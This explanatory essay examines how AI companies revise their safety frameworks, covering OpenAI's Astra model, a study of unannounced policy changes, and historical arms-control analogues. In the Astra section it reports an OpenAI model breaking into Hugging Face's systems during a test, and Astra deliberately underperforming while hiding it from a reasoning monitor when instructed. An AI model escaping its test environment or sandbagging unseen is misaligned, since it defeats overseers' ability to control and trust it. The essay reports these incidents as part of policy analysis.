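In 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined critical persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and called it "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". Since 2025, no level of persuasive ability can by itself stop a release under the framework.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion to other policies, including investigations of influence operations and limits on using its products for political campaigning. The company's main reason was that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also argued that society as a whole has to deal with much of the problem.

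Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's case unconvincing and pointed to the old "critical" level. He is right about that level, since a model that could talk almost anyone into anything could presumably talk a power station's engineers into causing a disaster. OpenAI's case is stronger for the old "high" level, a model as persuasive as "a country-wide change agent", because that would be hard to test for. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, so it evidently thought a threshold in this area was workable.

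### If a rival releases first

The 2025 version allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards in a given area if another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI reasons that such a model would raise the danger for everyone and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it may then make the change only if it:

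- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition sets a minimum, which Anthropic's escape clause lacked, but the minimum depends on the rival's safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50. The last condition alone would let OpenAI go down to 51, and then to 31 if another company released a model that stopped 30. The first condition might prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition, and it could argue that one more lightly guarded model makes little difference once a rival's is available. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

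Another passage, on how OpenAI assesses safeguards, may matter more in practice. Before each release that the framework covers, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group of senior staff assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, partly by considering the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models. A careless rival can therefore influence the decision even if OpenAI never invokes the clause, in which case OpenAI has no duty to announce an adjustment.

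The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk, although the board can reverse the decision. Coggins and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* that the document promises much less than it appears to. They are right that the chief executive's power means that little is guaranteed. But he had the same power under the 2023 version, and the framework still affected what OpenAI did with Astra.

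### Astra reaches the Critical level

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI was tightening its security because of the breach when the first worrying results came in for Astra, a model that was not involved.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the breach | Paused some training of its newest models, including Astra, for two weeks |
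| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Said that its largest planned training run was still on hold, and promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with limits on its most advanced hacking abilities |

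Only some of this delay was due to the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face breach, while its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) presents the pause in non-compliant Astra work as a response to the possible Critical rating. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports a broader reason from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outpacing safety and alignment.

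OpenAI had good evidence for the Critical rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a test in which experts gave Astra a goal but no advice. In 29 hours it found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack. The build it attacked lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so the experts asked Astra to attack the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Tests by Irregular, an outside security firm, provided somewhat weaker evidence. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while OpenAI's previous model solved 34. But neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

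### Which safeguards OpenAI had to use

OpenAI's 2025 framework listed detailed safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. It required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it announced the rewrite only after Astra might already have reached it.

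OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra either. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that some of Astra's training and tests met the new security requirements, while many other tasks remained paused. OpenAI can argue that those requirements were the missing Critical standard, which the framework does not require it to publish, and that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating. On that reading OpenAI kept its promise, but it does not appear to have published a general Critical standard, so outsiders cannot check whether one existed before the work resumed.

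OpenAI applied substantial safeguards while developing Astra. It isolated the computers running the model, encrypted saved copies and monitored every use of Astra with tools. Staff were expected to stop a task if the monitoring system raised a top-priority alert and they could not establish within 30 minutes that it was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it as a coding agent.

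For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests more reliably and added filters that can block its answers. Another system watches for actions the user did not authorise and can pause the task, but it cannot automatically stop some tasks that outside software sends to Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted before the release that the monitoring system can also stop harmless work.

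In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write a sample attack on a known kind of flaw with standard access, and 92 per cent with access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security workers. OpenAI first opened Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to expand access through Daybreak Blue later.

### Would the 2023 version have allowed the release?

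Astra might not have been "critical" under the 2023 version. It clearly could not attack "all software projects", as the first definition required. But a model was also "critical" if it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI kept this second definition unchanged in 2025, and the browser attack arguably fits it. Either way, Astra was at least "high" without safeguards, so OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk to "medium" before releasing it.

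A "medium" model makes skilled attackers considerably faster but does not find and exploit serious flaws on its own. The standard version of Astra could plausibly have passed. It refused nearly all requests for sample attacks, and four outside firms found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure of the safeguards. OpenAI itself found new ways to get help with attacks and took steps to block them.

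The Daybreak Blue version would probably still have been rated "high" on the same tests, because it completes most of those requests. But OpenAI wrote in 2023 that restricting a release to trusted parties could count as a safeguard. If vetting users was enough to lower the risk to "medium", OpenAI could have released this version too.

If Astra was "critical" without safeguards, the 2023 version allowed development to continue only if OpenAI also had "dependable evidence" that the model would not start critically dangerous tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. Encouragingly, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems in a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach, whereas the previous model did so in 56 per cent of runs.

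It is debatable whether this was dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of the previous model's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra secretly trying to underperform. Although Astra had done this only when instructed to, the result also weakens confidence in the tests that put it below OpenAI's other thresholds, such as the one for automated AI research.

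The 2023 version would probably have allowed the release, so the 2025 changes do not seem to have been decisive. But under it, OpenAI would have had to rate the safeguarded model, and critics could have compared that rating with the written definition of "medium". The 2025 version required only a judgement that the safeguards were sufficient.

### The promised rewrite

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December 2026. Its 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes its safeguards during research, internal use and public release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the EU's AI law, is a separate document that predates the promise. In it, OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks, including where its practices go further than the law.

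OpenAI's framework needs a rewrite because it leaves the Critical standard blank, which makes it of little use once a model is Critical. OpenAI also wants the new version to cover training more fully, and the Hugging Face breach is a reason to do so. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the document as its models approach or reach the thresholds. OpenAI will therefore know where its models stand when it sets the new limits, and will be under pressure to choose limits they can meet.

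It is also unclear who now does the preparedness work. The 2023 version gave a dedicated Preparedness team the job of testing models and proposing changes, while the 2025 version assigns that team no duties by name. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Google DeepMind's "2x" and xAI's "may"

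Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The February 2025 version covered a model that could substantially accelerate progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. In September 2025 the company removed the doubling figure and replaced the dates with "historical rates". This made the threshold harder to apply, although the company presented its revised thresholds as sharper.

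The old figure was only an example, so Google DeepMind could have disputed whether a model near it met the threshold, but it gave outsiders something to measure against. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before would have closely matched the old example. Under the new wording, nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell whether a doubling counts as "substantial". The September version also covers only a model that *has been* used to speed up progress, while the earlier one included a model that *can* be. Anthropic, by contrast, added expected acceleration to its threshold in 2026.

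In 2025, OpenAI put a number on its own research threshold, but set it high. A model reaches the Critical level if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row, or if it is an agent better than any human researcher. A threefold speedup in research would not be enough on its own.

xAI published a draft risk management framework in February 2025 and a final version that August, about three months later than it had promised. The draft listed steps that xAI *would* take if it learned of an imminent catastrophe, including temporarily shutting down a system that made one much more likely. In the final version, these became steps that it *may* take.

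The earlier text was a draft, so xAI can say that it never fully made the promise. Some discretion in an emergency also makes sense, because shutting down a system that hospitals or the police rely on could itself cause harm, but xAI could have written that exception into the rule. A promise that xAI "may" shut down its own system adds almost nothing, because any company may already do that.

The final version did include some numbers. One of xAI's conditions for releasing a model is that it lies less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their beliefs when someone pressures them to. Anyone with access to the test and the model can check this bright line, but a model that lies in 49 per cent of cases would pass.

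## Counting unannounced changes to AI safety frameworks, 2025 to 2026

Google DeepMind removed the doubling figure from its threshold for AI research and told readers that it had sharpened its thresholds. OpenAI added a footnote saying that models derived from one below its High level ordinarily need no additional safety measures, and left this out of its twelve-item change log. To find out how common such omissions are, Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute counted them in *Silent Revision*, a September 2026 study.

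### From 710 commitments to one percentage

Zhu collected every public version of twelve AI companies' safety frameworks. Seven of the companies had revised theirs, nineteen times in total. For twelve of those revisions, Zhu traced each commitment from the old text to the new one and added any new commitments, which produced 710 entries. Anything a company undertook to do counted as a commitment, whether it wrote "must" or "may". Zhu then asked three questions about each commitment.

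1. What happened to it? The company may have kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, moved it to another document or a list of recommendations, or written it for the first time.
2. Was the change material? It was if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how firm the promise was, what the company would disclose, or what had to follow from a test result. Mere rewording did not count.
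3. Would someone who read only the company's own account of the revision learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction?

Meta, for example, wrote in its change log that the measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so Zhu coded that change as announced. Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". This did not tell readers that Microsoft would now discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six, so Zhu coded the change as partly announced. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. It replaced this promise with a discretionary clause without mentioning the change, so Zhu coded it as silent.

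The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. It has two forms:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes
- lenient rate = silent / all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes in 2025, of which 10 were silent and 14 partly announced. The unannounced share is 57 per cent (24 of 42) on the strict count, which includes partly announced changes, and 24 per cent (10 of 42) on the lenient count, which includes only silent ones.

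| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
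| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so Zhu calculated no rate for the 88 material changes they contain. If all 88 counted as silent, the overall strict rate would rise to 71 per cent and the lenient rate to 43 per cent.

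### Which way the promises moved

Companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 (75 per cent) of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70 per cent. Both figures exclude 173 new commitments, a third of them in Meta's rewrite. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, the 230 make up just under half of all changes.

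Weakenings were also harder to spot. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of them went unannounced (130 of 187), compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings (28 of 54). On the lenient reading, the figures are 33 and 30 per cent, so companies left out weakenings entirely about as often as strengthenings. The gap on the strict reading comes from changes that companies mentioned too vaguely for a reader to tell that they were weakenings, as Microsoft did with its review schedule.

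Structural secrecy could explain why a change log misses things, since its writers see only part of the document's effect, but it doesn't explain why the log would miss more changes of one kind than another. Zhu thinks a better fit is "decoupling", the theory that organisations show outsiders a formal structure that differs from what they do, and talk more about what they add than about what they loosen. Zhu does not claim that anyone meant to hide anything, because the people who write change logs may just be keen on the new parts. The gap is weak evidence for any theory of motive, since it appears on only one of the two readings and depends on 54 strengthenings.

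### Change logs, marked-up copies and replaced files

Longer explanations do not seem to cover a much larger share of the changes. On the strict reading, Anthropic's 14,274-word account of version 3.0 left 67 per cent of the changes unannounced, while Google DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1 left 48 per cent unannounced. The strict rate was 61 per cent for itemised change logs and 70 per cent for prose announcements, but with only eight revisions this difference could easily be chance.

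A marked-up copy shows every deletion and insertion. Zhu tested this on Anthropic's small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. The marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's two written summaries alone did not identify two of them. However, the copy did not indicate which of its 15 edits mattered or whether they made the policy stricter. A reader can work that out for 15 edits, but a complete rewrite like version 3.0, for which Zhu found no marked-up copy, would have nearly every line marked.

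Companies also replaced nine files without giving them a new version number. Most of the edits were trivial, such as correcting the spelling of a contributor's surname. The exception was Meta, which replaced version 1.1 of its framework in March 2025. The new file, also labeled version 1.1, no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable ones available, and Meta reworded the condition under which it would not release a model.

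Anthropic has a separate document for regulators, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Its change log describes four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them, so nobody can check the log against those texts there.

### How far to trust the numbers

AI models did much of the coding, with Anthropic's Claude making the first pass. Zhu, who had written the rules and had a hypothesis to test, settled the doubtful entries. When Claude repeated the work, its results often differed on whether a company had partly announced a change or not announced it at all. Zhu reviewed the disputed entries and reclassified about 80 silent changes as partly announced. The strict rate is the more robust of the two because it moved only from 67 to 64 per cent, while the lenient rate eventually fell from 53 to 30.

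Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. They agreed with Zhu about three-quarters of the time on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent, and their strict rates for the sample were 52 and 55 per cent, compared with Zhu's 58. No second person has coded any of the entries. Anthropic, which makes Claude, made 165 of the 392 changes. Nothing suggests that this skewed the results, but repeating the coding with another company's model would have been an easy check. Zhu has published the texts and the coding, so someone else can still run that check.

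The rate also depends on how finely one divides the text. If a whole section counts as one unit, the strict rate drops to 49 per cent. There is also no baseline for judging whether 64 per cent is high for corporate policies in general. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026), a preliminary study of how internet platforms notify users of changes, may eventually help provide one.

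A bigger weakness is that every material change counts the same. In October 2024 Anthropic let itself use interim measures where it had promised to pause, and Zhu found no mention of this in Anthropic's account. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause and explained why at length. Most readers would call the second revision more candid, yet it scores worse, at 67 per cent against 56 for the first.

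### Scores, grades and a log of broken rules

Three other groups have examined the same promises by different methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores the promises in the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the scoring and two more reviewed it. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, but a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

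Stelling and colleagues took each promise at face value, so a company that promised a lot could score well even if it did little. They disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic came first, but for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. They compared successive versions of the frameworks of only two companies, Google DeepMind and xAI. In one change they list, xAI replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency with a statement that it "may" do so.

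The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then assigned letter grades, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause, which reviewers called a "moving goalpost".

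This is only partly independent support for SaferAI's findings, because the institute's panel did the grading but used SaferAI's criteria and evidence for the part on frameworks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that prominent panel members share its concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that let others download their models. The grades are matters of opinion, but anyone can check the finding about pauses against the companies' own texts.

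The Midas Project, a nonprofit, keeps a public log called Watchtower of changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sorts the entries into evading, ignoring and changing the rules. Comparing policy texts, as Zhu did, can find only changes to the rules. When OpenAI released its first model rated High for hacking in February 2026, critics thought the rating also required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not fully put in place. OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that those safeguards were meant for models that could also act autonomously for long periods.

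xAI's case is plainer. A week after setting its limit on lying in the MASK test, it released a model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time. Gallagher reports its explanation, which was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In June 2026, according to *Silent Revision*, xAI replaced the limit with general criteria and gave no account of the change. The Midas Project chooses which cases to log and wants stricter rules, so its record cannot show how often companies keep their word. But it catches reinterpretations and breaches that the percentages miss.

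These projects can measure revisions only at companies that have a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twenty companies that had promised, at or after the 2024 Seoul summit, to write one, and twelve that had published one by December 2025.

### What the law requires when a company revises its framework

Zhu describes two sets of rules that now cover revisions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. In the EU, companies can sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Signatories must review their framework at least once a year, attach a change log stating how and why the framework changed, and send each update to the EU's AI Office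 within five business days.

Neither stops a company from weakening a promise. SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. The justification duty has not obviously made companies more forthcoming. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before 2026 and 67 per cent for the five since, though there are too few revisions to show that the law had no effect.

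Companies can also choose which document the law applies to. Gallagher argues that Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53, leaving its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. If so, Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause without giving the state a justification, although it did publish one.

xAI's June 2026 revision may be a better test of the law. Zhu counted 44 material changes in it and found no published explanation. If xAI is covered and those changes add up to a material modification, it should have published a justification by the end of July. But SB 53 does not define the term, and Zhu's definition applies to single commitments, whereas the law's applies to the framework as a whole.

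### Would a complete list of changes help?

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. OpenAI's list for its 2025 revision would have had 42 entries instead of 12, and Anthropic's list for version 3.0 would have had 86. A company that has just rewritten its framework could compile such a list in a few days at most.

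Such a list would be easier to enforce than a duty to give reasons. GAO needed a full review each time to establish what the presidents' reports on computer exports had left out, but anyone with both versions of a framework can find a missing entry in a list. Zhu's coders also agreed well on which changes were material. Most of their disagreements were about whether a vague sentence in a change log covered a particular change, and that question would rarely come up if each entry named one commitment.

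Deciding whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment would be harder. Zhu coded 54 changes as moving in both directions, and a company would probably call most of those improvements. The duty would also have to cover promises moved to other documents, since six of the eight relocations in the study went unannounced on the strict reading. A company could still reinterpret a rule without editing it, as OpenAI and xAI did, and a list would not make any weakening illegal. A list would also have made little difference when Anthropic ended its promise to pause, because that change was widely noticed.

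Outsiders can already produce such lists, as Zhu has shown, and the AI Office receives the versions it would need to do the same. A legal duty would mainly add the company's signed declaration that its list is complete, so leaving out a weakened promise would be a specific false statement.

### What the Federal Trade Commission could do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against companies for deceptive statements. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, in an investigation it had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents,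 safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

Neither report mentions safety frameworks, so the investigation may not concern them. But the FTC has asked about similar promises before. An earlier demand to OpenAI covered its public statements about the risks and limitations of its products, according to the law-firm article *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*. In September 2025 the FTC asked seven companies with chatbots how they enforced their own rules.

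Under American law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect their choices. The FTC has long applied this standard to privacy policies. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, an education company that had promised not to share customers' personal information, rented it out anyway and then rewrote the policy to allow this.

By analogy, the FTC would have the best case against a company that claimed to have a safeguard in place when it did not. An openly announced change would be hard to challenge, because companies reserve the right to revise their frameworks, and the FTC would need evidence that the company never meant to keep the original promise. The case against a silent weakening would fall between these two in strength. The FTC could argue that customers went on relying on the old text, but it would have to show that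 the promise mattered to them. That is easier with a privacy policy, which concerns the customer's own data, than with a promise to protect the public from biological weapons. The FTC's case would be stronger if the company had used its framework in advertising or in sales to businesses, so the request for marketing materials may be important.

A successful case would usually end in an order, and the FTC can seek fines if the company breaks it. The risk of such a case also gives a company's lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may". Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, and regard this as part of the accountability frameworks are meant to provide. But a company can avoid much of that liability by promising less. The same is true under SB 53, which fines companies for violating frameworks they write themselves.

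## Lines that held and what they have in common, 1959 to 2026

California can fine an AI company for breaking its safety framework, but the company may loosen the framework first. By contrast, once the US Department of Energy has tightened an efficiency standard for household appliances, an anti-backsliding rule in federal law forbids it to weaken that standard later. The rule has mostly held, and so have two treaties, the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers.

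### Nuclear tests in the open air

In April 1959 President Eisenhower suggested that if Washington and Moscow could not agree to end all nuclear tests, they could start by ending those in the atmosphere. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev refused, but he accepted much the same idea four years later. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the resulting treaty on 5 August 1963, and it entered into force on 10 October, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1963).

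The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. As the National Archives' *Milestone Documents* notes, it also covers "any other nuclear explosion" there, so a government cannot avoid the ban by saying an explosion is for excavation.

The negotiators drew the line roughly where they could detect a breach. An explosion in the open air sends radioactive particles downwind, and American aircraft had detected the first Soviet test in 1949 by collecting them. An underground test mostly produces tremors, which the instruments of 1963 could not always distinguish from an earthquake. The American physicist Albert Latter had also calculated that a bomb in a large enough cavity might produce tremors up to 300 times weaker, making a 30-kiloton test look like one of 0.1 kilotons. Washington therefore wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil,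 and Moscow would allow no more than three. They avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the ban.

It also made the treaty much less demanding. The three governments later carried out well over a thousand underground tests, and the American military chiefs had supported the treaty partly on condition that such testing continued.

Underground tests were still illegal if they caused "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the country responsible. This part held less well. In January 1965 a Soviet explosion meant to dig a reservoir sent debris as far as Japan. The United States asked for an explanation but did not press the matter, and some American tests leaked too. The governments never settled how much leakage mattered, whereas everyone could recognise a test in the open air.

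France and China never signed the treaty, according to the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973, and during the case French leaders announced that the 1974 tests would be their last above ground. The International Court of Justice ruled that these public statements legally bound France, even without a signed agreement.

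No member of the Partial Test Ban Treaty has openly tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1963, but one may have done so secretly. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash, typical of a nuclear explosion, over the ocean south of Africa. A White House panel thought it was probably not a bomb, but many intelligence analysts and later researchers thought it was. They mainly suspected Israel, which had joined the treaty. The US government had little reason to want proof that a friendly country had broken it.

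### Lasers that blind

In early 1995 a Chinese arms company was advertising a laser that could injure eyes at long range. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that was meant to disable enemy optics but could also blind people. That January the American delegate Michael Matheson told other governments that "we do not believe that such a protocol is advisable", because a ban could interfere with legitimate military lasers. The United States accepted a ban nine months later, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*.

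The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, whether "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch had campaigned for the ban, but its narrow wording probably helped it hold just as much.

| Laser | Position under the protocol |
|---|---|
| Weapon designed to blind soldiers permanently | Members may not use or transfer it |
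| Weapon designed both to blind soldiers and to damage sensors | The same |
| Dazzler designed to blind people for a few seconds or minutes | Allowed |
| Weapon designed to damage cameras or night sights | Allowed |
| Rangefinder that blinds someone by accident | Allowed, but armies must take precautions |
| Weapon designed to blind only people looking through binoculars | Outside the definition |

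The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans the use of lasers designed to blind permanently "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions." The wording after "or" avoids the gap in the 1899 gas declaration, which covered only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread harmful gas. But the protocol does not forbid members to make or store the weapons.

Dazzlers, lasers meant to blind people temporarily, are the most important devices the protocol permits. Once a laser beam has spread out, its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so it is 16 times as intense at 100 metres as at 400. A device that dazzles at one distance may therefore do permanent damage at a shorter one. American troops in Iraq used dazzlers to stop drivers at checkpoints without shooting them, which is a good argument for allowing the devices, although some soldiers injured the eyes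 of people on their own side. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding sailors with a laser. China denied aiming at them, but even if the Philippine account is correct, the protocol's ban would not apply, because the blindness was temporary.

Governments agreed to ban blinding lasers before most armies had them, and the US Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser in October 1995. The CIA has claimed that Iraqi lasers injured the eyes of more than 4,000 Iranians in the 1980s, but no government is known to have used a weapon of the banned type in battle since the ban. Acting early helps because no service has yet built its plans around the weapon, but the 1899 gas declaration also came before the weapon and failed. Blinding lasers were easier to give up than gas because soldiers can usually use a gun against the same target.

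### Standards that may only get stricter

The anti-backsliding rule in American appliance law bars the Energy Department from amending a standard to allow more energy use or lower efficiency. For showerheads and some other plumbing products, the rule also covers water use. Anyone whom a new standard would harm has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025).

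The main test came after the 2000 presidential election. In its last days, the Clinton administration published a standard that raised the minimum efficiency rating of central air conditioners from 10 to 13. The Bush administration postponed it and then chose 12, which it could argue was stricter than the standard manufacturers were still following. In 2004, an appeals court held in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* that publication had already fixed the minimum at 13, even though companies had years to comply. That standard took effect in 2006.

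A drawback of the rule is that only Congress, not the department, can relax a standard that turns out to be too strict. Senator Mike Lee, who wants to change the law, cites manufacturers' complaints that recent standards raised prices and saved consumers little, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Chairman Lee Introduces Energy Efficiency Reform Act of 2026* (2026).

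In May 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to eliminate or reduce 47 energy regulations, many of them appliance standards. The department offered several new readings of the anti-backsliding rule:

- It protects only the minimums that Congress wrote into the statute, so the department may undo its own later increases.
- It applies only to products that Congress named, and not to those the department added.
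- It does not apply to certain limits on water use.

The first reading would leave little of the rule, and the Congressional Research Service points out that it seems to conflict with the air-conditioner ruling. The third is stronger, because another appeals court has doubted that the department has the authority to regulate the water use of dishwashers and washing machines at all.

The Appliance Standards Awareness Project, which campaigns for appliance efficiency standards, says in *Senate Bill Would Block Efficiency Standards, Raising Families’ Energy Costs* (2026) that Lee's bill would give the government new powers to weaken existing standards and would itself cancel a furnace standard due in 2028. A Senate committee held a hearing on the bill in September 2026 (SEJ's *Bill Could Obstruct New Efficiency Standards for Appliances—and Repeal Old Ones* (2026)). The courts are also reconsidering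 the furnace standard. In June the Supreme Court set aside a decision upholding the furnace and water heater standards, citing the administration's plan to revise them (Law360's *High Court Reopens Review Of DOE Furnace Efficiency Rules*).

Walton (2026), in *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes*, reports that manufacturers welcomed the Department of Energy's plan for a more predictable way of setting standards but did not want it applied to standards that were already final. Manufacturers do not simply want weaker rules, because a company that has paid to redesign its boilers has little reason to help a competitor that has not.

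### What counts as a showerhead

In 1992 Congress limited "any showerhead" to 2.5 gallons of water a minute. The limit has never changed, but the government has repeatedly redefined "showerhead." The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2021) is the source for the history up to 2021.

| Date | What the government did | Limit for a unit with three nozzles |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Told companies that nozzles sold as one unit for one bather are one showerhead, and gave them two years to sell old stock | 2.5 gallons a minute |
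| 2013 | Wrote a similar definition into its regulations | 2.5 |
| December 2020 | Counted each showerhead in a unit separately, and excluded body sprays | 7.5 |
| December 2021 | Restored the 2013 definition | 2.5 |
| April 2025 | Repealed the definition, leaving only the words of the statute | Disputed |

Under the 2020 definition, an eight-minute shower could legally use 60 gallons instead of 20. The Energy Department could still maintain that it had not weakened the standard, because the limit remained 2.5 gallons per minute. A new administration, rather than the anti-backsliding rule, undid the change a year later.

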